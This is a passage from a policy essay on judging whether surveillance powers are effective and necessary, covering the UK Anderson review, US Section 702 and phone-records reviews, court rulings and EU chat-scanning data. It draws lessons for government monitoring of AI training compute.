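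This evidence shows that hacking produces intelligence, but it reveals much less about what bulk warrants would add to targeted ones, which is the question in the counterfactual test. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee had made this objection in February 2016, saying it had not seen "sufficiently compelling evidence" for bulk warrants when targeted ones could be so broad. Its chairman changed his mind after seeing more classified material and gave the search for unknown suspects as an example of when a bulk warrant would be needed.

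Anderson advised "very considerable caution". The power was untried, could take data that a person had never sent to anyone, and could do lasting damage to devices and networks. GCHQ's papers recorded computers failing after it had hacked them. But he proposed closer supervision as the remedy, and Parliament kept all four powers when it passed the Bill that November. The Board's demand for a "strong showing of efficacy" would be harder to meet with evidence of this kind. A government proposing an untried form of compute monitoring could argue as GCHQ did, from a smaller measure already in use, but it would likewise be asked what the larger measure adds.

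### Why the phone records finding did not settle the British case

Opponents of the Bill relied heavily on the Board's finding that the US phone records program had achieved very little. Anderson did not dispute the finding, but argued that it could not simply be applied to bulk acquisition, the British power that most resembled the US program.

The British data could include emails, texts and locations, none of which the US program collected. Officials quoted in the *Washington Post* in February 2014 said the NSA was collecting less than 30% of American call data, partly because people were switching to mobile phones. British analysts could also run more complex searches than the NSA's contact chaining, and for a wider range of purposes. The NSA used about 300 starting numbers in 2012, compared with MI5's 20,042 applications in 2015.

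These differences could have made the British power more useful, but they do not show that it was. The comparison of 300 with 20,042 measures only use, and wider uses also mean more intrusion. Anderson's better evidence was a set of 25 cases, some involving active plans for attacks in Britain. He concluded that bulk acquisition had contributed significantly to stopping terrorist operations and had "almost certainly" saved lives. The Board had found nothing comparable in its twelve cases.

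The two reviews also used different tests. The Board looked for a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation involving a threat to the United States. Anderson accepted a significant contribution at any stage of intelligence work, and thought that ruling out a line of inquiry could have value. The five US cases in which phone records gave only reassurance might have counted as successes under his test. But if he described the attack cases correctly, they would also have met the Board's stricter test, so the different tests only partly explain why the reviews reached different verdicts.

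### Liberty's objections

Liberty (2016), a British civil liberties group, published a critique within the month. It mainly objected that Anderson had tested whether the powers were useful, which few people doubted, and had left open whether they were necessary. On June 6, 2016, the security minister had promised in writing that the review would decide whether the powers were "necessary". The terms of reference, published the next day, did not include that word.

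Anderson explains in a footnote that he avoided the word because readers might take it to cover proportionality, which was outside his remit. Liberty is right that a proven operational case is not a finding of necessity. But Anderson did ask whether less intrusive methods would have worked, which is central to the necessity test, so Liberty's complaint applies more to his conclusion than to his method.

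Liberty also objected that the agencies had supplied the test. Anderson had asked them for one because the categories in the government's published case were inconsistent, and he himself decided that a contribution had to be "significant". Still, the agencies' three stages cover almost all their work, so a power that helps at all will probably help at one of them. Whether it passes the test therefore depends heavily on how strictly the reviewer reads "significant".

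Two of Anderson's three advisers had held senior posts at intelligence-gathering agencies, one at GCHQ and the other at the National Crime Agency. Anderson had written in 2015 that he had "not the slightest doubt" about the value of bulk interception, though he now said he was "not too proud to change my mind". Liberty blamed the choice of advisers on the timetable, since security clearance can take six months and the review lasted two. It noted that the Board had spent more than six months on a single program. Anderson could, however, build on his earlier nine-month review of surveillance law.

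Liberty's most substantial objection concerned its proposed alternative to bulk interception, which Anderson had not assessed. Under this proposal, equipment on a cable would pick out the communications of known targets and never store the rest. Anderson instead discussed targeted warrants that depend on the help of communications companies, and explained why these often fail abroad. Liberty's filter could not have found the extremist cell that, by Anderson's account, GCHQ uncovered only by searching for patterns of behaviour. But it might have been enough where GCHQ already had a telephone number or email address to look for.

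### Three reviews of Section 702

In the United States, the Board has done three reviews of Section 702, the program aimed at foreigners' communications. The Board does not call the program bulk collection, because analysts choose each target individually, though there were about 350,000 targets in 2025.

The Board was willing to find a program effective when the cases supported it. In July 2014, six months after its report on phone records, it found in its *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014) that the program's information was "valuable and effective". As Anderson summarises its reasons, the program had exposed terrorist plots that the government had not known about, and more than a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism used information from it. The Board also found that the program's looser procedures let the agencies monitor far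 more people, and start sooner, than if they had needed a court order for each target.

In the same report, the Board asked the government to develop a comprehensive way to assess the efficacy of its counterterrorism programs. The Board's *Recommendations Assessment Report* (2022) counted six of the report's ten recommendations as implemented, three as partly implemented and one as under way. Yet according to Lawfare, the Board's majority was dissatisfied in 2023 that the agencies still had no comprehensive method for showing Section 702's efficacy, and recommended that they develop one. The 2026 staff report does not mention such a method in its section on the program's value. Twelve years after the request, there is no sign in the Board's public reviews that the agencies have met it.

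In its 2023 review, the Board judged the country safer with the program, but it considered searches of the collected data for Americans' communications separately. The Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, quotes the Board as finding that the government had given "little justification" for the value of those searches. A favorable verdict on a whole program can hide the fact that one of its more intrusive uses adds little.

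The Board had only one member left by the third review, in April 2026, because the others had been removed in 2025 (Nextgov, *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions*, 2026). The Cato Institute (2026) dismissed the report as "a solo publication". That is somewhat unfair, since staff did the analysis and a full Board had approved the project in December 2024. But according to the report, no Board with a quorum voted on it, so it has less authority than the earlier two.

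The staff report calls Section 702 one of the country's most valuable intelligence tools. Its public evidence is mostly citation counts, Ratcliffe's testimony and examples supplied by the agencies. In one, Section 702 information "helped" the agencies discover and stop an attack on a concert in Europe. The report does not say how else they might have learned of the plot. It says the examples showed "unique value". The longer classified version may explain why, but the public cannot check.

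The report also contains figures that could support a better test. The FBI's searches for Americans' communications fell 87%, from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025, after Congress tightened the rules. If most of the earlier searches were valuable, the FBI should have lost something when it stopped making them. The staff warn that too few searches could cause the FBI to miss threats, but their summary of findings does not name one that it missed. This is only weak evidence that many of the searches were unnecessary, because a missed threat might not come to light for years, if ever.

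Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but its expiry has not yet shown what the agencies would lose without it. They can keep collecting until their last court authorisation runs out, reportedly in March 2027, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that in mid-November Congress had still not decided whether to restore the law through the annual defence bill. Six days before the expiry, two Senate committee chairmen had urged the administration to have the agencies identify the targets they might lose and other ways of collecting the same intelligence. An honest answer would come closer than any of the published percentages to measuring what would be lost without the program.

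### Who chooses the cases and who can check them

Agencies supplied most of the cases in these reviews, as they did for the phone records program, and they had an incentive to choose their successes. When such cases pass the test, the reviewer learns that the power sometimes matters but not how often. Anderson recognised that a few success stories could not prove a power's overall worth, so he asked for internal papers and evidence of failures. Neither Anderson nor the Board, in its phone records review, drew a random sample from the agencies' records.

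The people who know most about the alternatives also tend to have an interest in what the reviewer concludes. For example, GCHQ itself explained why a targeted warrant would not have worked in Afghanistan. Reviewers with investigative experience can test such explanations, as Anderson's team and the Board's staff did. The Board often rejected agencies' accounts of what they could have done without the surveillance, while Anderson usually accepted them. The published evidence does not show whether the British powers were harder to replace or Anderson was more trusting.

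Secrecy makes the disagreement hard to resolve. In one British case, Liberty argued that GCHQ could have found a group of extremists by tracing the contacts of people it was already watching. Anderson replied that the group used several means of communication to hide its activities, so tracing contacts would not have led to the crucial email address. Liberty had argued as well as it could without that detail, which the government's published summary left out, and nobody outside the review could check Anderson's reply.

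Academic researchers have the same difficulty. Over more than three years and some 40 papers, researchers on the EU-funded SURVEILLE project developed a way to score surveillance technologies on usability, ethics and human rights. They gave electronic mass surveillance medium scores for usability and traditional methods clearly higher ones. Anderson gave these scores little weight because the researchers had seen no classified evidence and called their own judgements "educated guesswork". But they did compare methods on a common scale, which the official reviews mostly lack.

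In 2015 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, whose members did have security clearances, reported on whether anything could replace bulk collection. It concluded that nothing could do so completely, because the government can examine a new suspect's past communications only if somebody kept them. This reasoning is sound, but it does not show how often old records change the outcome of an investigation, and the Board's twelve cases contain almost no evidence that they do.

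## How much effectiveness the law requires

Judges have usually ruled on surveillance laws without seeing the kind of case files that Anderson and the Board examined, but they have still had to decide how much a measure must achieve to justify an intrusion. Some courts require only that a measure be able to help, while several advisory bodies want evidence that it does.

### European courts: able to help

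A 2006 European Union directive required telephone and internet companies to keep records of all their customers' communications for 6 to 24 months, so that police could consult them when investigating serious crime. The records showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they had said. An Irish campaign group and more than 11,000 people in Austria challenged the directive in separate cases. The Court of Justice of the EU decided both cases in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) and declared the directive invalid.

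Two of the Austrian challengers and the Portuguese government had pointed out that the directive did not cover some ways of communicating, and that others let people stay anonymous. The judges agreed that this limited what the directive could achieve, but said it was not "such as to make that measure inappropriate" ("appropriate" is the Court's word for suitable). It was enough that the records gave police "additional opportunities to shed light on serious crime". The passage on suitability contains no figures on crimes solved.

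This leniency is surprising, because the judges had just said that such a serious intrusion called for strict review. They applied that strictness to necessity instead. They held that the importance of fighting serious crime could not by itself make the directive necessary. The directive covered practically the whole European population, including people with no link to any crime and people bound by professional secrecy. It did not define which crimes were serious enough to justify access to the records, and did not require a court or independent body to approve each request. It set the same six-month minimum for every kind of record, whether or not that kind was likely to be useful. It also did too little to keep the records secure.

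Of these faults, only the uniform storage period had much to do with effectiveness. The Court did not ask how many investigations the records had changed, or what police could have done without them. In a British case the following year, archived by GUARDINT, a research project on intelligence oversight, the UK government was defending its own retention law and complained that the EU judges had a "complete absence of evidence" before them about any country's system. The Court's own reasoning on suitability suggests that almost any plausible use to the police would have satisfied it.

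Germany's highest court had reached a similar result four years earlier, when it reviewed the German law that carried out the directive. The law made companies store the records for six months. Criminals could avoid this by using Wi-Fi hotspots, internet cafés, foreign telephone services or prepaid mobile phones registered under false names. But the judges wrote that suitability "merely requires that the attainment of the goal is facilitated" (German Law Archive translation, 2024).

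The judges also considered a less intrusive alternative, "quick freeze", in which companies start preserving a person's records only once there is a concrete reason, such as suspicion of a crime. They held that this would be less effective, because a company cannot freeze records it has already deleted. The US National Academy of Sciences committee reasoned the same way, and neither it nor the court said how often the older records would matter. The court held that parliament "may" treat the law as suitable and necessary, which left that estimate largely to the legislators.

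The German Federal Constitutional Court still declared the storage provisions void. Its *Judgment of the First Senate of 2 March 2010* (2010) called the storage an intrusion on a scale the legal system had never seen, and held that it could be proportionate only with strict rules on data security, permitted uses, openness and legal remedies. The law's rules did not meet that standard. The court ordered the deletion of records that companies had collected for the authorities but not yet handed over. It also warned that keeping such records left the state less room to collect other data about people under no suspicion.

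Neither court dealt with a harder form of the evasion argument, that the people a measure is meant to catch may be the ones who try hardest to avoid it. If all organised criminals used anonymous phones and only petty offenders used registered ones, the records would still "facilitate" some investigations but do little against organised crime. The German judges did consider whether the gaps made the law less intrusive, but thought the effect was small because the gaps were too small to give ordinary citizens a regular way of avoiding storage.

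The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, has paid more attention to evidence. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), it accepted that bulk interception was vital for identifying threats to national security, citing Anderson's conclusions among its reasons. But it found that the British system violated the right to privacy, partly because no body independent of the government approved the warrants. All three courts thus accepted that the surveillance could help but ruled against the government because of how it had designed the system.

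### American courts: how far a search helps

The US Supreme Court has asked a more demanding question. In 1977, police in El Paso, Texas, stopped Zackary Brown in an alley in an area known for drug dealing and arrested him when he refused to identify himself. In *Brown v. Texas* (1979), the Court ruled unanimously that the stop violated the Fourth Amendment. It said judges should weigh the gravity of the public concern, "the degree to which the seizure advances the public interest", and the severity of the interference with liberty. To weigh that degree, a court needs some idea of how much a measure achieves.

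In another case that year, *Delaware v. Prouse*, the Court used reasoning of this kind against the government. Delaware police had stopped drivers at random to check their licences. The justices saw no empirical evidence that this improved road safety, and thought officers would find more unlicensed drivers by stopping people who had broken traffic rules. They concluded that random checks would add only marginally to safety, a judgement about counterfactual contribution that they based mainly on common sense. They also objected that the practice gave individual officers unlimited discretion.

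*Michigan Department of State Police v. Sitz* (1990) tested how strictly courts would apply the idea. At a checkpoint for drunk drivers, Michigan police stopped 126 vehicles in 75 minutes, delaying each for about 25 seconds, and arrested two drivers, or 1.6%. An expert testified that similar checkpoints in other states led to the arrest of about 1% of the drivers stopped. The state courts had ruled against the checkpoints, partly because they considered them ineffective.

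The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the choice among reasonable police methods belonged to politically accountable officials, who understood the limits on public resources, and that *Brown* had not given it to judges. He distinguished *Prouse* because Michigan had offered some data, and noted that in 1976 the Court had upheld an immigration checkpoint with a lower success rate.

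Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, objected that nobody had shown that the checkpoint produced more arrests than the same officers would have made on ordinary patrol. He cited figures from Maryland, where 125 checkpoints had stopped about 41,000 drivers and led to 143 arrests, or 0.3%. Stevens had the better argument about measurement, since the checkpoint's 1.6% arrest rate doesn't account for what else the officers could have done. The majority did not claim to have made that comparison, and held that the Constitution did not require a court to make it.

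But a high success rate does not save a search that fails on other grounds. In Indianapolis, police stopped 1,161 vehicles at checkpoints meant to find illegal drugs and made 104 arrests, 55 of them for drug offences. The overall arrest rate was about 9%, more than five times the rate in *Sitz*. In *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), the Supreme Court still struck the program down, because its main purpose was ordinary crime control. The Court had allowed drunk-driving checkpoints because they dealt with an immediate danger on the road.

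*MacWade v. Kelly* (2006), a federal appeals court case, is closer to surveillance against a rare and catastrophic threat. After the London bombings of July 2005, New York police began searching passengers' bags at some subway stations. Officers chose people at a fixed rate, and anyone could refuse the search by leaving the station. The challengers argued that a bomber could walk away and enter the subway somewhere else.

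The city relied on testimony from two senior police officials and Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism adviser. They said terrorists prefer predictable targets, and that varying the times and places of the searches made an attack harder to plan. The city had no formal study of whether the searches deterred anyone. The judges accepted the testimony, asked only whether the program was a reasonably effective way to address the threat, and declined to second-guess how many checkpoints the police used or where they put them.

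American law therefore requires more than European law does at the suitability stage, but judges often rely on the government's own account of whether a measure works. The officials who testified in *MacWade* had designed or supported the searches. The court did less to correct for that conflict of interest than Anderson had in his review. Lu expects judges to defer in the same way on routine compute reports.

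### Advisory bodies: evidence that it helps

In April 2017, the European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent authority that advises EU institutions on privacy, set a stricter standard in a toolkit for officials who draft laws. Officials should describe the measure, identify the rights it limits, define its aim, and then choose the effective option that intrudes least. In the final step, they make a "combined, fact-based assessment" of whether the measure works and whether other options would be less intrusive. They also have to explain why existing measures are not enough. If a proposal fails at this stage, officials do not go on to weigh its benefits against the intrusion.

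The Supervisor based the toolkit on the Court of Justice's rulings, including *Digital Rights Ireland*, but moved effectiveness from suitability to necessity. The Court had dealt with it briefly under suitability, where a plausible use was enough. Under the toolkit's necessity test, the government must use facts to compare the measure with its alternatives. "Effective" in a European text can therefore refer to either a low standard or a high one.

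UN experts have also put the burden of proof on governments. In 2014 Ben Emmerson, the UN special rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism, reported that states using mass surveillance had not given the public a detailed, evidence-based explanation of why it was necessary. Three years later Joseph Cannataci, the special rapporteur on privacy, wrote that he had seen little or no evidence that some of the most intrusive measures in new French, German, British and American laws were effective or proportionate. He wrote this after Anderson's largely favourable review of the British powers.

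In a report also from 2014, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights puts the burden of proof on the government but sets a low standard for meeting it. The government must show that a limit on privacy has "some chance" of achieving its goal. The Board also put the burden on the government, but it required stronger evidence.

The Supervisor and the Board give advice, and the rapporteurs report to the United Nations, but none of them can strike down a law. The courts that can strike laws down have applied more lenient tests of effectiveness. A government that ignored the Board's standard would therefore be acting against serious advice, but not necessarily unlawfully.

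### Missing evidence on message scanning in the EU

A temporary EU law from 2021 addressed effectiveness more directly than the data retention directive did. EU privacy rules normally forbid companies to inspect their users' messages. The law let messaging and webmail companies choose to scan for child sexual abuse material and for "grooming", in which an adult approaches a child for sexual purposes. Companies that did so had to report how much they found and how often they were wrong. Member states had to count the children identified and the offenders convicted, and the European Commission had to use these figures to assess whether the law was proportionate.

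The first assessment appeared in December 2023. The European Commission's home affairs commissioner admitted that not all companies and governments had submitted "clear or complete data", but said that "detection saves children and stops perpetrators". She cited 119 children identified in Spain the previous year and 3,014 in Poland. Spain has more people than Poland, so much of the gap probably comes from different ways of counting.

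The second assessment, the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025), found the same problems. The companies calculated their error rates in different ways.

| Company | Error rate in 2024 | What the company counted as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.54% | Flagged items that human reviewers did not confirm (10 of 1,834) |
| Meta | 0.12% | Items restored after an appeal, out of all items acted on (1,800 of 1.5 million) |
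| Yubo | 13% | Cases flagged as grooming in which moderators took no action |
| LinkedIn | 0% | Account restrictions reversed, out of all appeals (0 of 0) |
| Microsoft | None given | Said it had too little data to calculate a rate |

Meta's rate leaves out anyone who was wrongly flagged and did not appeal. LinkedIn's 0% doesn't measure accuracy, because it divides zero by zero. Google's figure covers only the matching of files against known abuse images, which is much more reliable than judging new images or conversations. According to the Commission, some tools produce as few as one false alarm in 50 billion items. Microsoft scanned 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as abuse material, or roughly one in 370,000. At that volume, a tool with that error rate would produce about one false alarm every five years. Yubo's tools, which look for new material and grooming,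 were wrong in about one in eight of the cases they flagged.

Even perfect accuracy would not show how many children the scanning had protected. To measure that, the Commission needed figures from the member states, but these were too incomplete to give a reliable total for reports, children identified or convictions. The companies also did not say whether they had used the least intrusive technology available, so the Commission could not make the comparison that a necessity test requires.

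The Commission concluded that the data were "insufficient to provide a definitive answer" on proportionality, but added that there were "no indications that the derogation [the exception for scanning] is not proportionate". It reversed the burden of proof by treating insufficient data as a reason to leave the law in place. The Board would have considered this a failure by the program's defenders.

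The figures available to the Commission were incomplete, but they showed that authorities had identified thousands of children and that companies had removed millions of images and videos. Anderson might well have called that a significant contribution. But the figures don't show how many of those children the police would have found through other reports. The Commission also argued that a numerical standard would be inappropriate because abuse does such severe harm to each child. That is a good reason not to set a minimum number of rescues, but governments should still count them.

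### How the scanning law lapsed and returned

The law was due to expire on April 3, 2026. The European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026) records that members rejected an extension on March 26 by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions. Two weeks earlier, Parliament had backed a shorter and narrower extension to keep the measures "proportional and targeted", but talks with the member states had failed. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reported a March 26 warning about the effect on investigations from Catherine De Bolle, director of Europol, the EU's police agency.

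The lapse lasted more than three months. In the summer, the member states sent Parliament a text that would revive the law. According to the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive*, members voted 314 to 276 to reject it, but the rejection failed because at this stage it needed a majority of all members, not just of those voting. Parliament instead adopted amendments to exclude messages protected by end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and recipient can read. In July, Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reported that the law had returned.

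The gap could provide better evidence than either of the Commission's assessments. If companies did stop scanning, investigators could compare the cases they opened during those months with those from before and after. A fall in reports alone would not be enough to show that scanning had made a difference, since some reports duplicate others or lead nowhere, but a fall in the number of children identified would be much stronger evidence.

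The EU is also negotiating a permanent law, which critics call "Chat Control". The Commission's 2022 proposal would have let authorities order companies to scan messages, including encrypted ones. A draft study by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2023) concluded that such orders "would likely fail the proportionality test", and warned that tools for finding new material and grooming were much less accurate than those for known images. Negotiators have since provisionally excluded encrypted messages, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), a news summary by the anoni.net community. They still disagree about whether companies may scan for new material and grooming, and whether scanning should require a specific target and a judge's approval. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reported on December 2 that important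 points remained open six days before the talks were due to end.

### A new attempt at data retention

The Commission is considering a new data retention law to replace the one the Court struck down in *Digital Rights Ireland* in 2014. In June 2025 it announced a study of the law's likely effects, and a Council of the EU paper from that year says the Commission asked member states for "facts and figures". The Commission planned to finish the study in the first quarter of 2026 and possibly propose a law by the middle of the year, but in July the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) noted that the results had not appeared. Officials were still gathering this evidence, which the Court had never demanded.

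The Court may soon make general retention easier to justify for reasons unrelated to effectiveness. In September 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave the judges a non-binding opinion on a Belgian retention law, summarised in the Court of Justice of the EU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026). He advised that a country could require companies to keep everyone's traffic and location records if the companies stored each kind of data separately, with a "genuinely watertight" barrier that prevented anyone from combining the data to learn about a person's private life. The storage would still have to be strictly necessary. Belgium's law failed his test because it had no such barrier and let companies decide some essential matters, such as which data they needed to keep.

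Szpunar's approach limits the intrusion, which makes it easier to justify. Supporters of compute monitoring could use the same reasoning to defend a chip that reports only the total number of operations it has performed. They would still need to explain what the government could do with that total.

### From "does not work" to "not necessary"

Critics of surveillance often argue that a measure that does not work cannot be necessary. In its simplest form, the argument runs as follows:

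1. A measure is necessary only if no less intrusive option would achieve the aim as well.
2. Leaving things as they are is less intrusive than adding the measure.
3. If the measure contributes nothing, leaving things as they are would achieve the aim just as well.
4. A measure that contributes nothing is therefore not necessary.

This argument is valid, and the courts' suitability test already has much the same effect. The argument's weakest point is its third premise, because a measure can be useless alone and useful in combination. A chip registry could point a workload classifier to clusters that the government would otherwise not know about, and together they might find training runs that neither would find alone. A government can reasonably ask that such measures be judged together, but it then has to justify their combined intrusion too.

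Critics of a measure can usually say only that nobody has shown it contributes, and rarely know that it contributes nothing. A measure can work before anyone has proved it, so the lack of proof does not make it unnecessary. To conclude that it is unnecessary, critics need another premise, which is that a government may treat an intrusive measure as necessary only after showing that it works. This premise changes the requirement from "must be capable of helping" to "must be proven to help". It is a rule about who bears the burden when the evidence is uncertain, and it does not follow from the meaning of "necessary". Even with this premise, critics can conclude only that the government has not earned the right to use the measure, which might still be necessary in fact.

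Such a rule is reasonable for serious intrusions because the government usually holds the evidence, and because the intrusion is certain even when the benefit is in doubt. The European scanning law also suggests that, without the rule, companies and governments have little reason to improve their data, since the law can survive without better figures. They supplied poor data for the 2023 assessment and again for the 2025 one, and the law still returned after a short lapse.

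The main objection to requiring that surveillance be shown to work is that this would block untried measures. How much this matters depends on the size of the possible benefit relative to the harm. Let *p* be the probability that a measure works, *B* its benefit if it does, beyond what the best less intrusive option would achieve, and *C* the harm of the intrusion. The expected benefit exceeds the harm when *p* × *B* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*B*. If the benefit is twice the harm, the measure needs a more than 50% chance of working, but if the benefit is a hundred times the harm, a chance just above 1% is enough.

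The calculation supports the Board's view that milder intrusions need less evidence. But a government that exaggerates the benefit, *B*, can use it to justify almost any measure with almost no evidence that the measure works. A sensible rule would therefore require evidence for the size of the benefit as well as for the probability that the measure works. Human rights lawyers would add that some intrusions are wrong whatever the result of the calculation, and that privacy and security can't be measured in a common unit.

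Opponents of compute monitoring can make the same mistake when they argue that developers could evade it. Even if some developers could hide their training runs, monitoring may still contribute something, and the European courts are right on this point. But evasion reduces the benefit, so it still matters when a government compares monitoring with less intrusive options or weighs the benefit against the harm.

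How much a law's coverage counts depends on its aim. Suppose developers carry out 100 large training runs in a year, 97 by companies that would report them voluntarily and three by groups determined to hide them. A reporting law that captures the 97 and misses the three covers 97% of runs. If the aim is to find hidden runs, the law contributes nothing and fails even the lenient European test. If the aim is to keep a reliable public record of what the leading companies are doing, the same law could pass the test, provided that it gave the government information that voluntary reports would not.

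## Benefits that are hard to count

Two of the Board's five members thought the majority had asked for the wrong kind of evidence. Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, both former Justice Department officials, wrote separate statements opposing an immediate end to the telephone records program, though according to Medine they joined ten of the Board's twelve recommendations. Brand argued that reviewers cannot judge a preventive program simply by asking whether it has already been the key factor in stopping an attack. Nearly all the records would sit unread until the NSA deleted them. In her view, their main benefit was that analysts could search them immediately if a large plot emerged.

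Cook called the majority's analysis "inherently artificial" in written answers to a senator, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee as *Senator Grassley’s Questions for the Record* (2014). She thought the majority had asked, often years later, whether the program was the only tool that could have done the job, and had discounted the help it did give by imagining that investigators had used something else.

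Cook was only partly right about this. The majority accepted that a tool can be valuable without supplying the one critical clue, and it looked for seven kinds of value. It did rely on counterfactuals, but no one can tell what a tool adds without them. In her own statement, Cook urged the agencies to measure each program's value "in relation to other tools and programs", which also requires counterfactuals.

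The two members also thought the program did less harm than the majority believed. Brand stressed that the database held numbers without names, and Cook wrote that people saw less than 0.0001% of individuals' information. If the intrusion was that small, weaker evidence of a benefit could justify the program. Supporters of surveillance claim four benefits that a count of successes can miss: deterrence, ruling out threats, speed, and insurance against a rare disaster.

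### Deterrence

When a measure deters an attack, there is no case file to count, because the attack never begins. Neither Brand nor Cook relied on deterrence, and the argument fits the telephone program poorly because the program was secret until June 2013. Before then, it could deter only people who already suspected that something like it existed.

The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart examined the program's costs and benefits in a paper reported by Threatpost. They argued that terrorists had known for decades that the NSA was listening, and that Snowden's disclosures would mainly make communication more inconvenient for them. If so, terrorists were deterred mostly by a general belief that they were under surveillance, and this program added little to that deterrence.

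Inconvenience can slow a plot down, which is a benefit, but it can also push plotters towards methods that the program does not cover. Officials were referring to this second effect when they said the leaks had seriously damaged American intelligence. Publicity therefore tends to increase deterrence and reduce detection, so a government cannot claim the full value of both.

Good evidence of deterrence would include intercepted messages or interrogations in which plotters explain why they gave up a plan. Researchers could also compare attempted attacks before and after a measure became public, or in places with and without it. The judges in the New York subway case were satisfied with officials' testimony, which is weaker evidence.

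A compute-monitoring law would be public from the start, so it could plausibly act as a deterrent. A cluster of training runs just below the compute threshold, for example, would show that the law had changed developers' behaviour, but not that it had made anyone safer, since the developers might only be avoiding paperwork.

### Ruling out threats

Brand gave an example of the second benefit at a hearing in February 2014, transcribed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Report of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board on Reforms* (2015). If the government learned of a terrorist plot abroad and feared it had an American branch, telephone records showing that it had none might save officials from having to ground every aircraft in the United States. That would be very valuable, but a count of plots stopped would never include it. Cook added that clearing false leads can protect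 privacy, because investigators then leave innocent people alone.

The majority doubted that reassurance could justify collecting everyone's records, but that objection is about proportionality and does not show that the benefit was small. A stronger reply is that the Board's public report does not describe officials calling off a burdensome precaution in any of its five cases of this kind. To confirm Brand's argument, the agencies would need records showing that officials were considering such a precaution, searched the database, and dropped the idea because of what they found.

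They would also need to know how far to trust an empty search, which depends on coverage. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a foreign plotter has an American contact, and that the contact's calls are either all in the database or all missing from it. If the database covers every telephone, finding nothing removes the doubt. If it covers only 30%, the chance that a contact exists falls from 10% to about 7%:

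(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90) ≈ 0.07

Press reports in February 2014 put the NSA's coverage at 30%. Brand would not say whether the figure was correct, but she told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a permanent limit of 30% would diminish the program's value. Such a limit would remove most of the program's value for ruling out threats. Similarly, if a government searches a chip registry for undeclared clusters and finds none, the result is reassuring only if the registry lists most of the relevant chips.

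### Speed in an emergency

Brand thought the database's speed "could be critical in thwarting the plot" in a future emergency. The majority's report contains an even better argument for speed. Investigators who are short of time may never request the records of a suspect's less interesting contacts, so they miss some discoveries altogether when the system is slow. For example, two of those contacts might always call each other just after the suspect calls one of them, a pattern visible only in the contacts' own records.

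This is the easiest of the four benefits to test, because agencies can record when an analyst asked a question, when the answer arrived and when somebody acted on it. They can also run drills in which one team works through an old case with the database, another works through the same case with ordinary requests, and a reviewer compares what each team found and when. The records did not help to disrupt an attack in any of the majority's four urgent cases.

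Four cases are too few to show that speed would never matter. But they weaken the argument for bulk collection, because a government can also gain speed by paying telephone companies to answer urgent requests faster. Supporters of the database would have to show that the remaining delay would change the result.

### Insurance against a rare disaster

Some officials told the Board that the program was like a burglar alarm or a fire insurance policy, worth having even if there had been no break-in or fire. Brand made a similar argument. The favourite example was September 11, which Judge William Pauley relied on when he upheld the program in December 2013, in a passage that Just Security quotes. The Board's majority thought a targeted request would have been enough in that case.

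The comparison with fire insurance is weaker than it looks. A homeowner whose house has never burned can still learn from other people's houses how often fires happen, and can read in the contract what the insurer will pay. Nobody knew how often the kind of plot the telephone program was meant to detect would arise, or whether the records would expose it. The majority pointed out that the program had given no warning of the attempted attacks on the New York subway, on an airliner on Christmas Day 2009, and in Times Square in 2010.

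Mueller and Stewart dealt with this uncertainty by asking how effective a measure would have to be to justify its cost. According to Privacy SOS's *1,667 Times Square type attacks a year necessary to justify ‘security’ spending*, they had already calculated that the United States would have to prevent 1,667 attacks like the attempted Times Square bombing every year, or more than four a day, to justify its domestic security spending as a whole.

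They made what they called generous assumptions about the telephone program's effectiveness and concluded that it would be worth having only if its full cost was below $33.3 million a year. That cost included the NSA's own spending, the work of following up leads and the loss of privacy. They thought the program had probably played a part in about five of the government's 54 cases, whereas the Board counted twelve. In an extract in barnoldlaw's *Metadata* (2014), they conclude that the costs considerably outweighed any benefit.

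The program's budget was secret, but Mueller estimated in Marketplace's *What’s the hang-up with collecting phone data?* (2015) that it cost more than $100 million a year, three times the break-even figure. He started from what telephone companies spend on gathering and storing billing records. Companies need many of those records anyway to bill customers, so his estimate may overstate the cost the program added.

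The break-even method also shows why the insurance argument is hard to refute. A program that costs $100 million a year pays for itself if it prevents one $500 million attack every five years. If the feared disaster would cost $100 billion, the program needs to prevent only one every thousand years. Neither an agency nor a critic could show from experience whether a program achieves that.

But the value of this kind of insurance can change. Landau and Lubin argue that new ways of communicating and a different terrorist threat sharply reduced the value of the successor program that began in 2015. Brand herself wanted the government to conduct regular formal reassessments of the original program, in case newer tools had made it less useful. *Data Collection Lessons of Cost Benefit Analysis Skepticism and Legal Transparency* describes how the NSA had already ended a similar program, the bulk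 collection of internet records, after concluding that the records had limited value. The agency did so quietly, with no leak to force it.

### What zero successes can prove

The two federal judges who ruled on the telephone program in December 2013 also disagreed about its results. Judge Richard Leon noted that the government did "not cite a single instance" of the analysis stopping an imminent attack, while Pauley wrote that the program's effectiveness "cannot seriously be disputed", according to the extract from Mueller and Stewart on barnoldlaw. Statistics can help show how much Leon's point proves.

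Suppose a program has *n* independent chances to succeed, each with the same probability *p*. The probability that it fails every time is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%. At any higher success rate, a run of nothing but failures would be less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives

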